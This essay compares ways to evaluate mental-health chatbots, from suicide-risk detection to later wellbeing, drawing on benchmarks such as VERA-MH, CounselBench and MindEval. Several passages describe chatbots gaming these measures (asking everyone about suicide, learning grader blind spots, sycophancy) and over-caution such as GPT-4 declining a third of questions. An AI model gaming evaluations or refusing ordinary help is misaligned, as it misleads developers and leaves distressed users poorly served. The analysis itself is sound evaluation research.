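A diagnosis of depression does badly on most of these tests. Clinicians often disagree about it, the five-symptom threshold hides severity, the label can change how people see themselves, and a short chat seldom contains enough information to check it. Some other diagnoses do better on consequence. OCD, for example, can make reassurance harmful. The tests can rule targets out but can't show that a target is good, since correct spelling would pass three of them.

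### Immediate danger

Danger determines what the chatbot should do more clearly than any other target. If someone is about to take an overdose, the chatbot should stop whatever it was doing, whether the person has depression, schizophrenia or no disorder.

VERA-MH, an open-source safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, sorts its simulated users by suicide risk instead of diagnosis. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas for a language model to play, with 30 at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The team randomly assigned the other details, including age, money worries, isolation and recent upsets.

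Clinicians can judge danger from a transcript reasonably well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 90 simulated conversations from an earlier version of the test. Their estimates of the user's risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and nearly all the others were off by one level. Most of the mismatched estimates were too low, perhaps because the language model simulating the user made them seem less desperate than instructed.

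A chatbot could do well on this target by asking everyone about suicide. VERA-MH gives its worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", to a chatbot that doesn't ask when there are signs of risk. A chatbot that raises a false alarm gets only the middle rating, "Suboptimal". Since nine in ten personas carry some risk, constant asking would protect the chatbot in 90 cases and cost it a little in ten. Real users are very different. Even if the rate among people who write about distress were 20 times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for all weekly users, 97 in 100 of them would show no explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. (The comparison is rough, because a low-risk persona may have only passing thoughts of death.)

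The scoring is lopsided for good reasons. Asking about suicide doesn't seem to give people the idea, and a missed risk can be fatal. The chatbots that Bentley and colleagues tested also tended to ask too little. In half of the conversations, the grading model found that the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. A developer could keep the scoring, test the chatbot with many more users who are unhappy but in no danger, and report false alarms separately.

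Testing a chatbot only on danger would leave most of its conversations ungraded, even if it scored perfectly. Once the person who wrote the break-up message says they aren't suicidal, this target gives a developer no reason to prefer one reply to another.

### Severity, duration and effect on daily life

A wider target is how bad the distress is, how long it has lasted and how far it disrupts the person's life. Mental health first aid courses teach people without clinical experience to help friends and colleagues, and to use these three criteria to decide when someone needs professional help.

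Its guidelines come from the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds. Benson and colleagues, who used three sets of these guidelines to plan their study of referrals, explain that researchers send possible advice to two panels, one of practitioners and one of people who have lived with the problem. The panellists accept or reject each item and suggest changes, and the researchers keep an item only if at least 80% of each panel supports it. The Delphi studies were small, with 53 participants for depression, 30 for panic attacks and 76 for suicidal thoughts.

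The guidelines advise helpers to treat the person with respect, encourage them and give them hope of recovery. Helpers should suggest professional help if symptoms last a long time or interfere with daily life, and offer information about where to find it even if the person is reluctant. They should not try to diagnose the person or overwhelm them with information.

Severity does well on most of the tests. Two readers can easily agree that someone has missed four days of work, and a chatbot can mention those four days without suggesting that the user is a particular kind of person. A small result from Steenstra and colleagues also supports using degree rather than categories. They assigned each of their 15 simulated patients a level of depression, then had the patients fill in a standard questionnaire. The severity categories from the questionnaire matched the assigned ones poorly (a kappa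 of 0.33), but the scores put the patients in nearly the right order from least to most depressed (a correlation of 0.87).

Severity should also affect how much a chatbot writes. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a psychologist objected when a model offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy. The psychologist thought that so many choices could leave such a person unable to choose.

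The main difficulty is that people rarely say how many hours they slept unless someone asks. But if a developer rewarded a chatbot for establishing severity, it might go through a nine-question questionnaire before offering any help.

First aid guidelines also have limits as a model for chatbots. The panels' agreement doesn't show that their advice works. Rachel Richardson and colleagues reviewed trials of the training for Cochrane in 2023 and found too little good evidence to say whether it improves anyone's mental health. The guidelines also assume a human helper, who can notice that a colleague has lost weight, ask again a few days later and sit with them while they ring the doctor. Most people find it slightly awkward to tell a friend to see a doctor, so they probably do it only when they think the friend needs to. A chatbot can easily add the same advice to every reply, and users may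 stop reading it. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, so the advice not to overwhelm people would need to include a length limit.

### Chatbots as bridges to other people

Leah Ajmani and colleagues argue that a chatbot's purpose in these conversations should be to serve as a "bridge" to family, friends or mental health professionals, rather than to act like a clinician. People often turn to a chatbot in a crisis because they can't reach a professional or don't want to burden anyone they know. But contact with another person is an important part of getting through a crisis, so a chatbot can help by making that contact easier, for instance by helping someone write a text message they have been putting off. Benson and colleagues note that this closely resembles mental health first aid, and that recent policies in New York and California also emphasise referral.

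Some users already set similar limits for themselves. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used language models for support. The participants found the models useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social problems. Their experience of therapy had shaped these limits. Someone who has never had therapy may find it harder to tell when a problem is beyond what a chatbot can handle.

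A bridge isn't always enough. People in the same interviews valued being able to talk immediately, without judgement and at their own pace. Someone who wants 20 minutes of help sorting out their thoughts at two in the morning may not want a chatbot to refer them to anybody, and there may be nobody to refer them to. Purohit and Heuer cite an average of one mental health professional per 100,000 people in low-income regions, compared with 60 in high-income countries.

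Counting referrals is the obvious way to measure a bridge, but it would reward reflexive referrals. The models that Benson and colleagues tested were already much more likely to refer people once a first mild symptom appeared, and rewarding the count would push them further. The count could also miss the most useful bridge for the break-up message, which is probably to a friend who is free on Saturday. The transcript would not show whether they met unless the person came back and mentioned it.

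### The problem as the person describes it

Danger and severity both leave out the break-up. Psychologists' established way to include such events is case formulation, a working explanation of why this person has this problem now. A common version covers the problem, what made the person vulnerable to it, what triggered it, what keeps it going and what protects them. The break-up message gives only the problem and the trigger. The person might also lie awake rereading old messages, which could keep the problem going, and might have a sister who rings every evening, which could protect them.

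A formulation can lead to specific help. For example, if rereading messages keeps the person awake, they could leave their phone in the kitchen overnight.

One weakness of formulations is that therapists may not agree on them. In the 1990s Jacqueline Persons and colleagues found that therapists who heard the same interviews agreed better about patients' obvious problems than about the beliefs underlying them. Tailoring treatment to a formulation also doesn't always help. Dietmar Schulte and colleagues treated 120 people with phobias and found that a standard treatment did at least as well as an individually planned one. The risk of an unfounded formulation is greater with chatbots, because a language model can write a moving paragraph about someone's fear of abandonment from a single sentence.

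The Power Threat Meaning Framework, which Lucy Johnstone, Mary Boyle and colleagues published through the British Psychological Society in 2018, is an alternative to diagnosis. Its questions are about what has happened to a person, how it affected them, what sense they made of it and what they had to do to survive, rather than what is wrong with them. "Power" includes violence, poverty and discrimination as well as influence within a family.

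Critics object that the framework is hard to test, neglects biology and treats too much distress as a response to adversity. It fits poorly when someone becomes depressed while their life is going well, and some people who value their diagnosis felt dismissed by it. It could also fail the identity test, because "survivor" can become an identity just as "depressive" can. A chatbot that looked for power and threat in every story might lead someone to see an ordinary break-up as mistreatment.

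A chatbot needs neither theory if it responds to the problem the person described and asks what help they want. Raters can agree on at least part of this. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to questions from a public counselling forum. For ratings of how well an answer fitted the writer's circumstances, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82. Alpha is a measure of agreement related to kappa, and 1 is again perfect agreement.

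But people can be wrong about what would help them. Someone with OCD may want reassurance, and someone with a delusion about their neighbours may want help exposing them. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for giving users whatever help they asked for, the chatbot would become sycophantic. People also understate their troubles, so a chatbot that addressed only the stated problem could give sleep tips to someone who was planning suicide.

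### Grading what the chatbot does

A developer can also grade the chatbot's conduct without classifying the user. OpenAI's taxonomies partly do this by describing good and bad replies. Several public evaluations describe in more detail what earns a high score.

VERA-MH grades a chatbot on whether it notices signs of suicide risk, asks about them, guides the user to human help, talks supportively and respects the limits of an AI. A chatbot that diagnoses the user gets the worst rating, at least in conversations that involve some risk. In the current version, another language model grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. For each of the five criteria, it checks for the most serious faults first, and the first fault it finds determines the rating. Belli and colleagues chose this method partly because it gives developers a particular fault to fix.

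The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study used a similar form. Three of them rated each conversation, with an alpha of 0.77, and the alpha between the grading model and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, had trained on the form and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The raters were not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings, and the most common disagreement between two clinicians was between the best rating and the worst. They disagreed on 34% of ratings for guiding the user to human help, which is a problem for using that guidance as a target.

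CounselBench's main test uses 100 real questions instead of simulated patients. The questions cover 20 topics, including grief and the end of relationships, and most of the topics aren't disorders. Professionals rated answers from three models and from human therapists for overall quality, empathy, fit, accuracy and toxicity. They also flagged any diagnosis or treatment advice that should come only from a licensed professional.

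The results show that caution can lower the quality of answers. GPT-4 declined to answer about a third of the questions and recommended a professional instead. Raters flagged only 7% of its answers for giving professional advice, but gave it 3.28 out of 5 for overall quality. Llama 3.3 scored 4.29, with 14% flagged. Training only on the flag would favor GPT-4's answers, although the same raters thought Llama's were much better. The therapists did worst on both measures, scoring 2.60 with 17% flagged, though their answers were informal forum posts.

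MindEval grades whole therapy conversations on five scales from 1 to 6: clinical competence, ethics, response to the patient, the relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness. A model plays 50 patients, each with a life story. Some have lost a partner through death or a major break-up. Their profiles give levels of depressive and anxious symptoms instead of diagnoses, and about half are severe. No model tested as the therapist averaged above 3.83. Most wrote too much. The average score rose when Pombal and colleagues limited them to fewer than four sentences per turn.

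Psychologists agreed much less about these scales. When two of them compared two models' conversations with the same patient, they agreed on which was better 53% to 76% of the time, depending on the pair of psychologists, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*CARE-Bench* (2025) is a Chinese benchmark that bases its simulated clients on real counselling cases and scores the relationship, empathy and counselling skills.

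HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, covers health in general. Doctors wrote marking criteria for each of 5,000 conversations, and a grading model uses them to award or deduct points. Pombal and colleagues object that HealthBench grades only the final reply and gives every model the same fixed conversations, which makes it easier to game.

Steenstra and colleagues' framework grades quality of care and risk across up to four therapy sessions. Quality of care includes the therapeutic relationship, the patient's progress and how closely the AI follows motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. In a crisis, the AI should assess the danger, calm the situation, recommend emergency services and, where possible, alert a human supervisor.

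| Evaluation | What it grades | Evidence of agreement | Are its users defined by diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Response to suicide risk | Alpha 0.77 between clinicians | No, by level of risk |
| CounselBench | Quality and safety of single answers | Alpha 0.72 to 0.83, none given for the flag | No, real questions |
| MindEval | Therapeutic skill | 53% to 76% on which model did better | No, by life story and severity |
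| HealthBench | Criteria written for each conversation | Grading model agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another | No, by health question |
| Steenstra and colleagues' framework | Care, crises and later harm | Crisis detector correct on 93% of 40 test statements | Yes, all have alcohol use disorder |

Most of these evaluations have moved away from diagnosis. The figures on agreement aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that clinicians agree more easily on whether a chatbot made a specific mistake than on how good its therapy was. CounselBench is a partial exception, since its raters agreed well on broad qualities such as empathy. Its answers came from four very different sources, which may have made the good ones easy to pick out.

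A chatbot's conduct is visible in the transcript by definition, but people still have to decide what good conduct is, and the evaluations contradict one another. VERA-MH's best rating for guiding people to help requires a chatbot to offer evidence-based coping strategies, but in CounselBench, suggesting a technique such as mindfulness can count as unauthorised medical advice. Diagnosing a user is among the worst things a chatbot can do in VERA-MH, yet one of MindEval's psychologists praised a model for "naming and calling out the depression under tones" in a conversation, then complained that its suggestion wasn't an evidence-based treatment for depression. Graders can still think in terms of diagnoses even when the answer key doesn't include them.

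Models used as graders add their own errors. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four models missed between 15% and 23% of the instances that the clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. The nine models that Li and colleagues tried as judges mostly gave inflated scores and seldom detected the toxic or inaccurate sentences that professionals had flagged. A chatbot trained on such grades can learn to make the mistakes that its grader misses.

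These evaluations are also cheap enough for developers to use as targets. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's model at about $220, so a developer could run VERA-MH on every new version. They cite Goodhart's law, which they adapt as "when an evaluation becomes a target, it ceases to be a good evaluation." Each run generates new conversations, but the 100 personas stay the same, so a model could become good at handling those personas in particular.

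### How the person is doing later

Good conduct matters mainly because it should help people. Pombal and colleagues accept that scores like theirs will always be only a proxy for whether people get better.

Steenstra and colleagues tried to answer that question with a simulation. Between sessions, a language model generated an account of each patient's week and recorded anything that went wrong, such as a relapse or a quarrel. Each AI provided 30 courses of treatment, with up to four weekly sessions in each. Plain ChatGPT had the fewest adverse outcomes, at 217. When the researchers gave it detailed instructions for motivational interviewing and for handling a crisis, it assessed danger more often, but adverse outcomes rose to 362. If real patients reacted the same way, this would be a strong reason not to trust conduct scores.

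But another group of simulated patients read a government booklet about drinking and had 489 adverse outcomes, an average of 16 each within four weeks. Four of the 30 simulated courses ended in suicide. Real people who read such a booklet don't fare nearly this badly. The figures reflect how a language model depicts therapy going wrong, so they are poor evidence about which AI is safer.

The researchers included a deliberately cruel AI, and all its patients quit after the first session. Its patients had fewer recorded self-harm crises than those of the other AIs, probably because they left before they reached that point. A company that counted crises in its own chats with real people could also improve its figures by driving desperate people elsewhere.

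A company could avoid the guesswork by asking real users. It could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a chatbot and ask them two weeks later how they were sleeping and coping. Random assignment matters because many people feel better a few weeks after a break-up whatever anyone says to them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the company would need answers from about 1,570 people per version. Although that would be a large trial for a university, it would involve only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

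Wellbeing questions can measure how much better or worse someone feels without requiring a diagnostic label, but the results can mislead. People who feel worse may not answer, and if more of them drop out of the group using one version of the chatbot, that version will look better than it is. Someone may also report feeling better because they now talk to the chatbot every night and have stopped ringing their friends, so the questions should also cover contact with other people. A company that instead measured satisfaction or time spent in the app, because these are easier to collect, might reward the chatbot for encouraging that dependence.

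Wellbeing is also an imprecise training signal. If someone sleeps better after two weeks and 60 messages, nobody can tell which message helped. A developer would probably have to train on the chatbot's conduct and use wellbeing to check whether that conduct was worth rewarding.

### How the targets compare

| Target | Agreement | Degree | Consequence | Identity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
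| Diagnosis of depression | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor |
| Immediate danger | Fairly good | Partial | Very strong, for a few people | Fairly good | Good if the person is open about it |
| Severity, duration and daily life | Good on plain facts | Good | Good | Good | Good if the chatbot asks |
| The problem and the help wanted | Good on the problem, poor on its causes | Poor | Good | Good if the chatbot adds no theory | Fairly good |
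| Conduct of the reply | Poor to good, depending on the question | Only if the rules include it | Good | Good if the rules forbid labels | Good |
| Later wellbeing | Depends on the user's own report | Good | Poor for any single reply | Good | Poor |

No target meets every criterion, but their weaknesses differ, so a developer can combine them. The chatbot can use danger to decide when to interrupt the conversation, severity to decide when to suggest a doctor, and the person's own account to decide what to talk about.

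### Three replies to the break-up message

The message was: "I've slept badly and felt empty for three weeks, ever since we broke up." A chatbot whose developer rewarded it only for detecting danger might reply:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Are you having any thoughts of suicide or of hurting yourself? If you are, please call or text a crisis line now. You don't have to face this alone.

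If the target were severity, duration and daily life, the reply might be:

> I'm sorry. Three weeks is a long time to sleep badly. How many hours are you getting, and is it starting to improve? Are you managing to eat and get to work? If it hasn't improved in another couple of weeks, or if it gets worse, it would be worth seeing a doctor.

And if the target were the person's own problem and the help they want:

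> I'm sorry about the break-up. What's hardest at the moment, the nights or something else? We could work on the sleep, or you could just tell me what happened. Is there anyone you'd like to see this weekend?

The table gives each reply a rough score from 0 to 2 on each test.

| Test | Danger | Severity | The person's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Consequence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
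| Identity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Visibility | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The danger reply is easy to check, because it either asks about suicide or doesn't. But it would suit almost any sad message, and if the answer is no, the chatbot learns little about what to do next. It names no disorder, though it might make someone who was only heartbroken feel treated as a patient. Its rating under VERA-MH would depend on whether emptiness after a break-up counts as a sign of suicide risk. If it doesn't, the question is a false alarm rather than best practice.

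The severity reply loses a point on agreement because clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether two more weeks is the right length of time to wait. The third reply loses one on agreement because raters may differ on whether it should have offered advice straight away, and another on visibility because only the person's next message will show whether they wanted any of the help offered.

The severity reply has the highest total, but many people would probably still prefer the third reply. The severity reply reads a little like a form, and none of the five tests measures warmth. A developer could get most of the benefit of both by keeping the third reply and adding one question, "Are the nights getting any better?" If the person replied that nothing was getting better and they couldn't see the point any more, the chatbot should ask directly about suicide.
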